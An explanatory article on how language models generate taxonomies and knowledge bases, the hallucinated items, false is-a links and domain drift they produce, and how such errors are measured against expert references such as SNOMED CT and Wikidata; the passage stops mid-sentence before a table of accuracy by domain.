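# Hallucination and domain drift in taxonomies and ontologies generated by language models, and how to detect them against expert references

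## Taxonomies, expert references and the meaning of hallucination

A taxonomy is a hierarchy in which each concept is a kind of the one above it. Biologists, hospitals and online shops depend on taxonomies and on the ontologies and knowledge bases that people build around them. Building these structures is slow and costly, and Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* that subject experts often don't know how to build an ontology. Researchers have therefore tried giving the job to large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on huge collections of it. The results can be useful, but they also contain items that do not exist, levels that mix very broad concepts with very narrow ones, and branches that leave the subject. Researchers often look for these faults by comparing the generated structure with one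 that specialists maintain.

Most published measurements are of models from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models have appeared since, so an error rate measured on GPT-3.5 in 2023 is not a bound on the error rate of a model from late 2026.

### A hierarchy of goats

Here is a very small taxonomy:

- goats
  - dairy goats
    - Saanen

Each entry is a node, one concept in the hierarchy. "Goats" is the root, the node that sets the subject. The link from a node to its parent is an is-a relation, the claim that everything under the lower concept also falls under the higher one. Every Saanen (a white Swiss breed kept for milk) is a dairy goat, and every dairy goat is a goat. In *Ontology Development 101*, a beginner's guide from Stanford, Noy and McGuinness state the same rule by calling the lower concept a "kind of" the higher one.

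*Semantic Relationships used in Controlled Vocabularies*, a text based on the American standard for thesauri, describes an "all-and-some" test for checking such a link. The link between "Saanens" and "dairy goats" passes because all Saanens are dairy goats and some dairy goats are Saanens. Placing "goats" under "farm animals" fails because wild goats are not farm animals.

Funk and colleagues formally define a concept hierarchy as a set of concepts with a relation ⊑ ("is a kind of") that is reflexive (C ⊑ C for every concept C) and transitive (if C ⊑ D and D ⊑ E, then C ⊑ E). Because of transitivity, a hierarchy that places Saanen under "dairy goats" and "dairy goats" under "goats" implies that every Saanen is a goat without stating it. Transitivity also means that one false link near the top produces false claims about everything beneath it. The definition allows a node to have more than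 one parent, so Saanen can sit under both "dairy goats" and "Swiss breeds".

Two other relations, instance-of and part-of, can be mistaken for is-a. Flora, an individual Saanen, is an instance of the breed, not a kind of it. English uses the same form for both relations, as in "Flora is a Saanen" and "a Saanen is a dairy goat", and the thesaurus text lists "IsA" as a name for both. An udder is a part of a dairy goat. A thesaurus may arrange kinds, instances and parts in one hierarchy as long as each link is of a recognized type. A strict taxonomy includes only kinds, so placing "udder" under "dairy goats" would be an error.

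Much of what people know about goats does not fit into is-a links. The fact that the Saanen comes from Switzerland can be written as (Saanen, country of origin, Switzerland), with a subject, a relation and an object. A fact in this form is usually called a triple. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a domain and the relations among them, usually with a taxonomy as its backbone. A goat ontology might specify that every breed has a country of origin and that the value must be a country. Adding Flora, her owner and her date of birth produces a knowledge base, which Noy and McGuinness define as an ontology together with its individual instances, though they concede that the boundary between the two is not sharp.

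### Expert references

An expert reference is a taxonomy, ontology or database that specialists curate and researchers use as a standard of comparison. For example, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) publishes the periodic table, and SNOMED International maintains SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. Wikidata, the free knowledge base that supports Wikipedia, fits this definition less closely because volunteers edit it, and many of them are not specialists. It is still useful because it covers many subjects and gives every item a stable identifier.

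Some of these references give stronger grounds than others for calling a generated node wrong. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) separates grounded taxonomies from conceptual ones. A grounded taxonomy records findings about nature, and scientists revise it as evidence comes in. The paper's examples are the classes of animals, the chemical elements and the minerals. A conceptual taxonomy records somebody's choice of categories, as in the paper's examples of online harmful content, logical fallacies and the risks of language models. IUPAC recognizes 118 elements, so a model that lists a 119th is wrong unless a new one has been discovered. But if a model adds a kind of harmful content missing from the experts' list, the addition may be a good one. The paper therefore gives credit for new items only on conceptual topics.

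The distinction seems to be one of degree, because the same three-line hierarchy combines the finding that Saanens exist and give milk with the choice to sort goats by what farmers get from them rather than by size or origin. Noy and McGuinness make it a basic rule that no domain has a single correct model and that the best one depends on the intended use. Even a well-grounded reference is therefore stronger evidence of whether a breed exists than of where it belongs in the hierarchy.

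### How a model writes a list

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Before the conversion, the scores are divided by a setting called temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, after the words "Dairy goat breeds: Saanen,", the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "Alpine", 0.2 to "Toggenburg" and 0.1 to a name that belongs to no breed (treating each as a single token). At temperature 2 the probabilities become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and at temperature 0.5 about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A higher temperature therefore makes the output more varied and unlikely tokens more frequent. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and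 colleagues, 2024) reports that this raises the risk of hallucination. The procedure by itself does not check whether a breed exists.

### Matching and counting

Suppose a model lists ten dairy breeds, a registry lists eight, and six of the names match. Three standard measures follow.

precision = matches ÷ generated nodes = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

recall = matches ÷ reference nodes = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67

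Precision falls when the model adds things the registry lacks, and recall falls when it leaves out things the registry contains. F1 combines the two and is low when either is low. A model that names only one breed, correctly, has perfect precision, a recall of 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22.

Each of the four unmatched items may be a false name, a genuine breed that the registry omits, or a registered breed under another name. Precision counts all four as mistakes. Davidson and colleagues use a measure called soundness, the share of generated nodes that are relevant, correctly placed and not duplicates, whether or not the reference contains them. They describe it as a measure of precision, but the two can differ. If two of the four unmatched items are genuine breeds, soundness is 0.80 while precision stays at 0.60. Their counterpart to recall is completeness, the share of the reference's concepts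 that the generated hierarchy contains.

Comparing a generated taxonomy with an expert reference requires a way to decide whether two names mean the same thing. Exact spelling comparison fails to match "Saanen" with "Saanen goat". Embedding similarity can match names that are spelled differently. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their closeness, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and a researcher accepts all pairs above some threshold as matches.

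Terms whose vectors are close can still mean different things. Saanen and Toggenburg, for example, are different breeds of goat, but their vectors may well lie near each other because both are Swiss dairy breeds. Davidson and colleagues note that embedding methods can struggle in specialized fields and miss subtle differences of meaning. Funk and colleagues found one such difference when GPT-3.5 (2023) proposed both "chocolate porters" and "chocolaty porters" as kinds of drink. According to the model's descriptions, brewers add chocolate or cocoa to the first, while the second only has a chocolate-like aroma. Comparing the names alone would probably have merged them.

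### What the surveys mean by hallucination

The term "hallucination" became common in work on translation and summarization, where the program always has a source text to follow. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is something the source can neither confirm nor refute, such as an added sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. Extrinsic content may be true, but *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the summarization models of that time were erroneous.

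Chatbots often answer without a source text, so Huang and colleagues proposed a second pair of categories, factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination departs from verifiable facts. It may name the wrong entity (Edison as the inventor of the telephone), state the wrong relation (Edison as the inventor of the light bulb, which he improved), or make something up, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the context the user supplied, or the model's own earlier statements.

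The distinction between factuality and faithfulness errors does not exactly match the one between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a factuality hallucination can be either intrinsic or extrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) finds that faithfulness errors largely overlap with intrinsic ones and factuality errors with extrinsic ones, and that the field has no unified scheme.

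*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treats factual error as a separate problem. By this definition, a model that repeats an old classification of animals from its training data after zoologists have revised it is out of date but not hallucinating. The distinction is reasonable for people who train models, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it for its tests. It is less useful to someone checking a generated taxonomy against a current reference, who usually cannot inspect the training data.

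Neither the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction nor the factuality/faithfulness distinction fits generated taxonomies well. Among the errors that Funk and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 is "solar eclipse" as a subcategory of "moon". Solar eclipses involve the moon, but they are not a kind of moon. A bare request for subcategories of "moon" includes no source text to contradict, so the node counts as extrinsic, but so does every correct node the model produces from memory. The label therefore does not separate correct nodes from wrong ones. The node is also both a factuality error, because the is-a relation is false, and a faithfulness error, because the request was for subcategories and an eclipse is not one. The most serious problem for a checker is that a search for "solar eclipse" in any encyclopedia succeeds, so confirming that the term exists does not catch the error. "Angora" under "dairy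 goats" would pass the same check, because Angora is a real breed, although farmers keep it for mohair.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that fits best. It judges each claim in an output as true, false or unknown relative to a chosen reference, which may be a document, a database or a simulated world, with a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. For a taxonomy, the reference is an expert one, and each node implies two claims: that the thing exists, and that it is a kind of its parent. For "solar eclipse", the first claim is true and the second is false. A claim that nobody can evaluate remains unknown and does not automatically count as a hallucination, so items with no match in the expert reference should initially be treated as unknown. Every verdict depends on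 the chosen reference being correct.

Common usage is somewhat wider. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) count content as hallucinated if a model fabricates it without reliable grounding, whether or not anyone can prove it false. A workable definition for generated hierarchies is plausible content that is false or unsupported, whether an invented item or a false relation. Content missing from one registry is not necessarily unsupported.

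### Three faults among the goats

Suppose a model extends the small hierarchy above by adding "Lake Thun Longhair" under "dairy goats". This entry is a hallucination because no such breed exists, although the name is believable for a Swiss breed.

The model then places "European dairy breeds" and "Saanen does in their second lactation" beside "Saanen". Both are real kinds of dairy goat, but the first covers dozens of breeds and the second only part of one. This is inconsistent specificity, in which nodes on the same level differ widely in how general they are.

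The model also lists "Alpine", short for the Alpine goat. When the program later requests the subcategories of "Alpine" without mentioning goats, the answer includes "Alpine skiing", and below that "slalom". Slalom is a kind of Alpine skiing, but the branch has left the root's subject, which is called domain drift.

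## How a language model is made to generate a hierarchy

The shortest way to get a taxonomy from a language model is to ask for the whole tree in one prompt, such as "Write a taxonomy of goats, three levels deep". The model writes each line with the earlier lines in its context, but no later step checks the nodes. If the answer leaves out fiber goats, it probably leaves out Angora too, and if the model writes a false heading, it goes on to add entries under it. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Davidson and colleagues found that direct prompting covered on average about half of the concepts in six expert taxonomies, compared with roughly three quarters for a longer procedure.

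Longer procedures split the job into many small calls and copy answers from some calls into the prompts for others. Copying makes checks possible but also carries early mistakes into later steps.

### One concept at a time

In 2023, Funk and colleagues built a procedure around GPT-3.5 that takes a single seed concept as input and uses it as the root of the hierarchy. A program then explores the hierarchy node by node. It sends each question separately, so the model has no information from earlier answers except what the program copies into the prompt.

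Suppose the program has reached "dairy goats". It first prompts the model to say whether the concept has any generally accepted subcategories, yes or no. If the model answers "no", the branch ends there, even if that answer is wrong. If the model answers "yes", the program prompts it to list the most important subcategories.

Funk and colleagues wanted the most probable answers to the listing prompt, but they could not get the probabilities from OpenAI's interface, so they estimated them by repeating the prompt. Their program sends it 100 times at temperature 2 and keeps only the first token of each answer. Suppose 60 answers begin with "Sa", 25 with "Al", 12 with "Tog" and 3 with something else. With a threshold of 10, the program keeps "Sa", "Al" and "Tog". It then sends the listing prompt once more for each of these tokens, with an instruction to start the answer with it, and combines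 the three lists. Funk and colleagues set the threshold between 5 and 20. A lower threshold finds more concepts but also admits more bad ones.

A second setting, top_p, offsets the high temperature by restricting the draw to the most likely tokens, here those whose probabilities add up to 0.99. In most cases, this cuts about 100,000 possible tokens to fewer than 100. But the frequency count supports only the first token of each list. The program takes the rest from one answer at temperature 0, so an invented breed in fifth place can be included without appearing often.

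Next, the program asks for a brief description of each listed item and copies the descriptions into later prompts. It also adds the seed concept and the parent to the existence and listing prompts, because a short name such as "Alpine" means little without them. Including the whole path from the root brought little benefit and seemed to encourage attribute inflation, in which the model creates ever narrower concepts by adding qualifiers to a name. The descriptions help, but the model generates them from the same training as the names, and a wrong description stays with the concept through every later check.

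Each candidate then faces four questions:

1. Is it a specific instance or a subcategory of the seed concept?
2. Is it a part or a subcategory of the seed concept?
3. Can it count as a subcategory of the seed concept?
4. Do people typically understand it as a subcategory of its parent?

In the goat hierarchy, question 1 should remove Flora, question 2 should remove "udder", question 3 should remove "Alpine skiing", and question 4 should remove "Angora" from under "dairy goats". Funk and colleagues found question 1, about instances, very effective and question 2, about parts, somewhat less so. If the answer to question 3 or 4 is "no", the program gives the model the description and asks for a clearer name, so "Alpine" might become "Alpine goat". If the new name also fails, the program drops the candidate. None of the four questions tests whether the candidate exists, so the invented "Lake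 Thun Longhair", described as a Swiss milk breed, could pass them all.

The last step is to insert each new concept into the hierarchy. To find all of the concept's parents without asking the model about every pair, the program uses the KRIS algorithm, a 1992 search method designed for sorting the concepts of formal ontologies. The search starts with the most general concepts and asks the model whether the new concept is a kind of each one. When the answer is no, it skips everything below that concept. A second search works from the bottom up to find concepts that belong under the new one.

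These shortcuts are safe only if is-a is transitive, and GPT-3.5's answers sometimes were not. The model put hospitals under healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities under commercial buildings, but denied that hospitals were commercial buildings. It also accepted coffee as a hot beverage and iced coffee as coffee, which by transitivity would make iced coffee a hot beverage. Funk and colleagues imposed transitivity anyway. Once the program accepts a concept under a parent, it places the concept under all the parent's ancestors without asking the model. A mistaken "yes" therefore spreads down the hierarchy. After a mistaken "no", the search skips a whole branch and misses any true links inside it.

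Insertion also handles synonyms. If the model's answers imply that two concepts are each a kind of the other, the program asks the model whether people use the names interchangeably in the context of the seed. If not, it asks which concept is narrower. This caught many false synonyms, but the finished goat hierarchy still lists "Nigerian Dwarf" and "Dwarf Nigerian" separately.

Funk and colleagues ran the procedure on nine seed concepts, for about $44 in total:

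| Seed concept | Concepts kept | Dismissed by verification | Prompts per concept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 545 | 227 | 38 | $4.07 |
| Animals | 976 | 273 | 34 | $7.68 |
| Buildings | 402 | 624 | 36 | $2.96 |
| Diseases | 982 | 497 | 50 | $11.05 |
| Drinks | 240 | 73 | 22 | $1.03 |
| Fuels | 131 | 66 | 26 | $0.74 |
| Goats | 24 | 15 | 22 | $0.11 |
| Music | 453 | 89 | 46 | $4.30 |
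| Plants | 1,385 | 435 | 41 | $12.45 |

During verification, GPT-3.5 rejected 61% of its own candidates for buildings but only 22% for animals. These shares do not measure how many rejections were correct or how many errors remained. Funk and colleagues judged quality only by looking through the results, an evaluation they call subjective. They thought most of the concepts were meaningful and on topic, but they noticed gaps. For example, a goat hierarchy includes the Miniature Nubian but not the Nubian, a milk breed they consider more important.

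Insertion, which comes at the end of the procedure, had a large effect on the results. The insertion search, which relies on question 4 alone, produced 1,089 of the 2,473 direct links in the plant hierarchy. For animals, the program stopped asking for subcategories at the fourth level, but 651 of the 976 concepts ended up deeper than that because the search can place a concept under another that is already at the limit.

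The capitalization and language of the seed can also affect how many concepts the model generates. *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports runs from May 2024 in which GPT-3.5 Turbo also grew hierarchies from a seed concept. The seed "coastal ecosystems" produced 5 concepts, while "Coastal ecosystems", with a capital C, produced 18 in one run and 20 in another. The Portuguese equivalent produced 36 in lower case and 24 with a capital. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the variation.

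### Level by level, with a critic

Davidson and colleagues' system, Simula, produces training data for other models and generates taxonomies to map the variety that the data should cover. The input is a description, such as a request for a dataset of stories about cats. A language model proposes factors that could vary, such as cat type, story format and intended audience, and either the model or a person accepts or rejects each one. Each accepted factor becomes the root of a taxonomy, and the user sets its depth.

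The program works breadth-first, which means that it finishes one level before starting the next. For each node on the current level, it does the following:

1. It asks the model N times for children of the node. The prompt contains the user's description, the node's ancestors and siblings, and a plan for the level.
2. It pools the N answers.
3. It sends the pool back in a separate call that tells the model to act as a critic. The critic may add, remove, merge or edit children to make the list more complete, sound and even in detail. The revised list goes into the tree.

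When the level is complete, the program can ask for a plan for the next one, based on all the new nodes.

For "goats" with N = 3, the answers might be "dairy, meat, fiber", "dairy, meat, show" and "milk, meat, mountain goats that live in zoos". The critic could merge "milk" with "dairy", remove the zoo animals and add "pet goats". Repeating the request brings in less obvious children, because a child needs to appear in only one answer to enter the pool. Funk and colleagues' threshold would discard a rare beginning, whereas Simula leaves most of the filtering to the critic.

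The critic and the proposer are the same model with different instructions. Davidson and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models judge answers better than they produce them. The critic's prompt contains the whole list of children, unlike Funk and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, so the critic can spot duplicates and gaps. But a child the critic adds enters the tree without further checks.

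The program can save time by expanding many nodes in parallel, but then no expansion has access to the results of the others. A shared plan sets the level of detail for all of the new nodes, so a poor plan affects the whole level.

Omissions carry over to later steps more directly than other errors do. Davidson and colleagues call the result "progressive coverage loss". In their example, a cat taxonomy that lacks "big wild cats" can never reach the species below it. The critic can restore the missing branch only while the program is expanding its parent, because the algorithm does not return to a finished level.

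Simula also has no insertion search. The program attaches each new node to the parent it was expanding and does not check whether the node also belongs elsewhere. If "Saanen" is generated under both "dairy goats" and "Swiss breeds", the tree contains two separate Saanen nodes.

*ReLTEx* (2026) uses a shorter cycle to extend an existing taxonomy. The model receives the path to a node and the node's existing children, and must generate exactly K new children at the same level of specificity. A model judge, which is a language model instructed to grade the output, then assesses each suggestion separately. The fixed number is a likely source of errors. If a node is missing only two children and K is five, the model has to add three that don't belong.

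### Facts first, classes afterwards

The GPTKB method starts with individual things and deals with their classes later. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* to write out GPT-4o-mini's factual knowledge as a knowledge base.

The input is a seed entity, in this case the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The prompt instructs the model to return all the facts it has about him as triples, including at least one "instanceOf" triple that gives his class, such as (Vannevar Bush, instanceOf, person). It also suggests how many triples to return, from 50 to 100 or more for a very popular subject down to 5 or 10 for an obscure one. Without that hint, the model returned lists of similar length for every subject.

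A second prompt sorts the objects of the triples into named entities and other values, such as dates. The program queues the new entities and queries the model about each in turn. The crawl started from Bush and reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The choice of seed makes little difference because well-known entities are densely connected. The sorting step matters more, because early crawls without a good filter drifted into translations and other facts about language.

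An invented entity can lead to others at this step. The prompt calls for an empty list when the model has no information about a subject, and in the 2024 run the model returned empty lists for about half of the 5.8 million entities. But if the model instead returns several triples about an invented entity, the program adds any named entities among their objects to the queue.

The crawl produces a web of facts with 103,000 different class names attached, many of them duplicates. To reduce them, the program goes through the names from the most to the least frequent. It compares each with the more frequent ones by embedding similarity and merges it with the closest if the similarity exceeds a threshold:

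threshold = 1.4 × log(frequency of the name) ÷ log(frequency of the commonest name)

The program limits the threshold to between 0.75 and 0.95. If the most common class occurs 100,000 times, a class that occurs 1,000 times has a threshold of 1.4 × 3 ÷ 5 = 0.84, and one that occurs 10 times has the minimum of 0.75. Rare names therefore merge more easily, which removes many variants but puts specialized classes at the greatest risk of being merged into a neighboring class.

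The program then builds a taxonomy. It asks the model for a small tree of general categories in a single prompt, and for a score from 1 (most general) to 10 (most specific) for each class. It inserts the classes from most general to most specific. For each class, it starts at the root and asks the model which branch the class belongs under, then repeats the question down the tree until no branch fits. The model then rewrites that part of the tree to include the class and may create new classes in between. The program does not go back up after choosing a wrong branch. If it puts "dairy goat" in the branch for food products, it looks for a place only among food products, and the misplaced class can then lead the model to put other classes in the wrong branch.

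The method has had three main runs, all from the same seed:

| Version | Models | Triples | Entities | Time | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

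The 2024 figure includes trial runs. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same method with a different model. Both crawls stopped at a limit of ten layers, but in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) found that crawls confined to one topic often end without one.

The 2026 version changes how the program distinguishes entities. Earlier versions relied mainly on the name, which merges Munich the city with *Munich* the film and treats "New York City" and "The Big Apple" as different entities. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, give each entity an identifier, a one-sentence description and a list of alternative names. When the program prompts GPT-5.1 for facts about Munich, it includes the description, so the prompt specifies which Munich is meant.

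For every entity name in the answers, the program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini compares their descriptions with the triple containing the name and returns a verdict of match, no match or unsure. If none matches, GPT-5.1 writes a description from the triple, and a second comparison checks the new entity against existing ones with exactly the same name. The second comparison is useful for names like "Faculty of Law", which 309 separate entities share in the finished knowledge base.

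The procedure reduced about 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities and kept 131,990 entities separate from others with the same name. A version that identifies entities by name alone lists 365 members of the eurozone, which actually has 21. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, partly because it sometimes treats a country and its government as two entities.

In the companion paper *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) explain that merging entities during the crawl lets later facts accumulate on the right entity, but a false merge also affects the facts collected afterwards. A manual check found 9 errors in 100 merges of different names and 2 in 100 merges of identical names. One error joined Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, to a namesake who became Holy Roman Empress a century later. Since the merged entry has the empress's description, later requests for facts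 will be about the empress.

The descriptions can also be wrong, because each one starts from a single triple. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, present a tool for crawls on a chosen topic and report that one triple is often not enough to tell which of several entities with the same name it refers to. A wrong description then leads to errors in the second comparison, so their tool adds the topic to the prompt that requests the description. They also found that disambiguation takes about eight times as many calls per triple. On ancient Babylon with Llama 3.3 70B, calls per triple rose from 0.27 to 2.32.

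GPTKB 2.0 merges duplicate classes, such as "Film" and "Movie", but none of its three operations (asking for facts, recognizing entities and disambiguating them) arranges the classes in a hierarchy. Building a taxonomy would still require something like the 2024 insertion procedure.

### Starting from documents

All of these procedures draw on what the model retained from training. Another approach gives the model documents and asks it to organize their contents. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) tests two such methods, TnT-LLM and CLIMB, on material from software engineering. The prompts contain the documents, an explanation of what each one represents, the purpose of the taxonomy, and limits on the number of layers, top-level categories and lowest-level categories. The study excluded one collection because 206 of its 677 items were too long for a model that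 accepts 131,000 tokens.

*AutoOntic* (2026) extracts concepts from text and places each one by putting up to two questions to a language model. The first is whether any existing concept on the same level is more general than the new one. If the answer is no, the second is whether any is narrower. The prompt for the first question specifies that being part of something, happening during it or merely being associated with it does not count as is-a, which addresses errors such as placing "solar eclipse" under "moon". But if the model wrongly answers "yes" to the first question, the program skips the second, so any narrower concepts on that level may stay where they are.

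When a model builds a taxonomy from documents, a checker can compare the output with them. If a node has no basis in the documents, the model probably added it from memory or misread a passage. GPTKB 2.0, by contrast, attaches no references to its triples, so a checker has to look for evidence elsewhere. The documents also limit what the taxonomy can cover. A taxonomy built from the records of Swiss dairy farms will contain few meat goats, however accurately the model reads the records.

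## Invented items and false relations

A generated hierarchy or knowledge base contains many small claims, and hallucination takes five main forms in them:

- an invented item, such as "Lake Thun Longhair" under "dairy goats"
- an invented identifier, such as a Wikidata number for the Saanen that Wikidata has never issued
- a false is-a relation, such as "Angora" under "dairy goats"
- another relation presented as is-a, such as "udder" under "dairy goats"
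- a wrong value for a real subject, such as (Saanen, country of origin, Austria)

Looking up each name by itself would expose only the first two errors.

*On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2023) classifies hallucinations more coarsely, in triples that OpenAI's models produced in the format of DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. The triple (Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx) is a "content hallucination" because it is false. The triple (Reading, location, Jamie Foxx) is an "ontology hallucination" because DBpedia's rules require a location to be a place, and Foxx is a person. A program can detect the ontology hallucination from the rules alone, but it needs facts about marriages to detect the content hallucination.

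### Things and identifiers that do not exist

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) made up 100 names, some plausible ("Valdora Strait") and some absurd ("Milan Flying Public Transport System"), and inserted each into the GPTKB prompt, which calls for an empty list if the subject is unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 returned 213 triples about 22 of the names, DeepSeek V3.2 returned 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout returned 617 about 91. Llama returned triples about the most names, but DeepSeek returned far more for each name it answered, 45 on average.

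These counts may slightly overstate the problem, because a few of the names resemble real things. "International Airport of Andorra" is on the list. Andorra has no airport, but one across the border in Spain has Andorra in its name, and a correct triple about that airport would count as a hallucination.

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of 15 relations with made-up subjects, so the right response is always to decline. Models were more likely to supply a value when the relation was close to linear, meaning that a single linear formula roughly converts the model's internal vector for any subject into the vector for the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across four models. The paper's hypothesis is that other relations depend more on information about the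 particular subject, so the model is more likely to decline when it has none. The name "Lake Thun Longhair", for example, suggests that the animal comes from Switzerland but gives no hint of who first bred it.

Identifiers are a harder case because most are arbitrary, and nothing in the word "Saanen" indicates its number in Wikidata. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the right identifier for only 8% of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of abnormalities seen in patients. Further training on pairs of terms and identifiers helped models with new pairs only when the identifiers were gene symbols, which carry some meaning, rather than arbitrary codes. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier and Platt (2025) found that exposure to the identifier was the best predictor of a correct answer from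 GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

Newer models still invent identifiers. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for the SNOMED CT codes of the medical terms. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the March 2025 US edition. Counting each distinct code once raises the range to 19%–55%, because most of the invented codes appeared only a few times.

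Almost all the malformed codes had the wrong check digit, a final digit calculated from the others. Another 3% to 5% of the codes were real but retired. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it gave the correct LOINC code in some places and the code for the size of a tumor in others.

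Many codes that did exist were also wrong. When the models received the exact terms to code, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate. About 45% of its codes were right, 14% did not exist, and 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and the company's software supplied many of the reference answers. That may bias the accuracy figures against the language models, but it doesn't affect the share of nonexistent codes, which depends only on SNOMED CT. When a program supplied five candidate codes from SNOMED CT for each term, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each.

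### False is-a links

Funk and colleagues give three examples of false is-a links from GPT-3.5: fungi as non-flowering plants, solar eclipses as a kind of moon, and normal forms as a kind of propositional logic. Biologists once classified fungi as plants, so the model may have repeated an outdated view from its training data. Normal forms are standard ways of writing logical formulas, not a kind of logic. In all three cases the child is closely related to the parent, so the link looks reasonable at a glance.

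They put confusion of is-a with instance-of or part-of in a separate group, though they say it could count as a special form of hallucination. GPT-3.5 listed Yale as a subcategory of Ivy League universities and Scrabble as a subcategory of word games, when both are instances. It also put toes under feet and knees under legs, when toes and knees are parts. Some errors could go in either group. For example, the model presented the relation between "solar eclipse" and the moon as is-a, when it is some other relation.

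Some of these errors do more damage than others. "Yale is an Ivy League university" is true, so the link is wrong only in a taxonomy that excludes instances. Classifying toes as a kind of foot is worse because it is false, and everything below "toes" inherits the error.

Funk and colleagues rank the errors only roughly and give no counts. In early versions of their procedure, departures from the domain were the most common error, followed by attribute inflation, false is-a links and confused relations. The order varies with the subject. For example, part-of errors were very common in a hierarchy of body parts.

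*OntoLearner* (2026) counts the false is-a links that open models accepted and the true ones they missed. On the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, Qwen3-8B accepted 159 false links and missed 4 true ones. On MDSOnto, an ontology for materials data science, Qwen3-Next-80B accepted 3 false links and missed 43 true ones. The paper concludes that the bias reverses between the two ontologies, but Qwen3-0.6B accepted far too many links on both.

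A model can also mistake an is-a relation for a synonym. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies* (2025), the most common error was labeling a broader or narrower topic as the same topic. One model did this with 42 pairs and made the opposite mistake with 22. In a taxonomy of goats, this error could merge "Saanen" into "dairy goats" and delete the breed. The study attributes most of these errors to shared words in the two terms and to inconsistent definitions in the source ontologies, so some of the disagreement may come from the references rather than the models.

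Models that link separate ontologies also make false links between concepts that share words. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) reviews 85 invalid links, many of which connect machine-learning concepts such as "Training" to microscopy procedures with similar names. The model also confused tools with the tasks they are used for.

### Wrong values in GPTKB v1.5

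The crawl of GPT-4.1 that produced GPTKB v1.5 started from the entity Vannevar Bush and moved outward in layers. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) took everything from the first layer and sampled 100 triples and 100 entities from each later layer.

For each triple, they searched the web for the subject and object together and passed snippets from the top five pages to Llama 3.1 70B, which labeled the triple true, plausible or false. For each entity, they searched for the name alone and used the same model to classify whether the results confirmed that the entity exists.

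The judge labeled 75% of the triples true, 5.5% plausible, and 19.5% false. Taking equal samples from each layer gives small layers as much weight as large ones, but this probably matters little because accuracy was about the same throughout the crawl.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The two figures measure different things, because the model chooses from supplied answers in MMLU but had to decide which facts to state in GPTKB.

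Accuracy also varied by domain, shown here from the highest share of false triples to the lowest:

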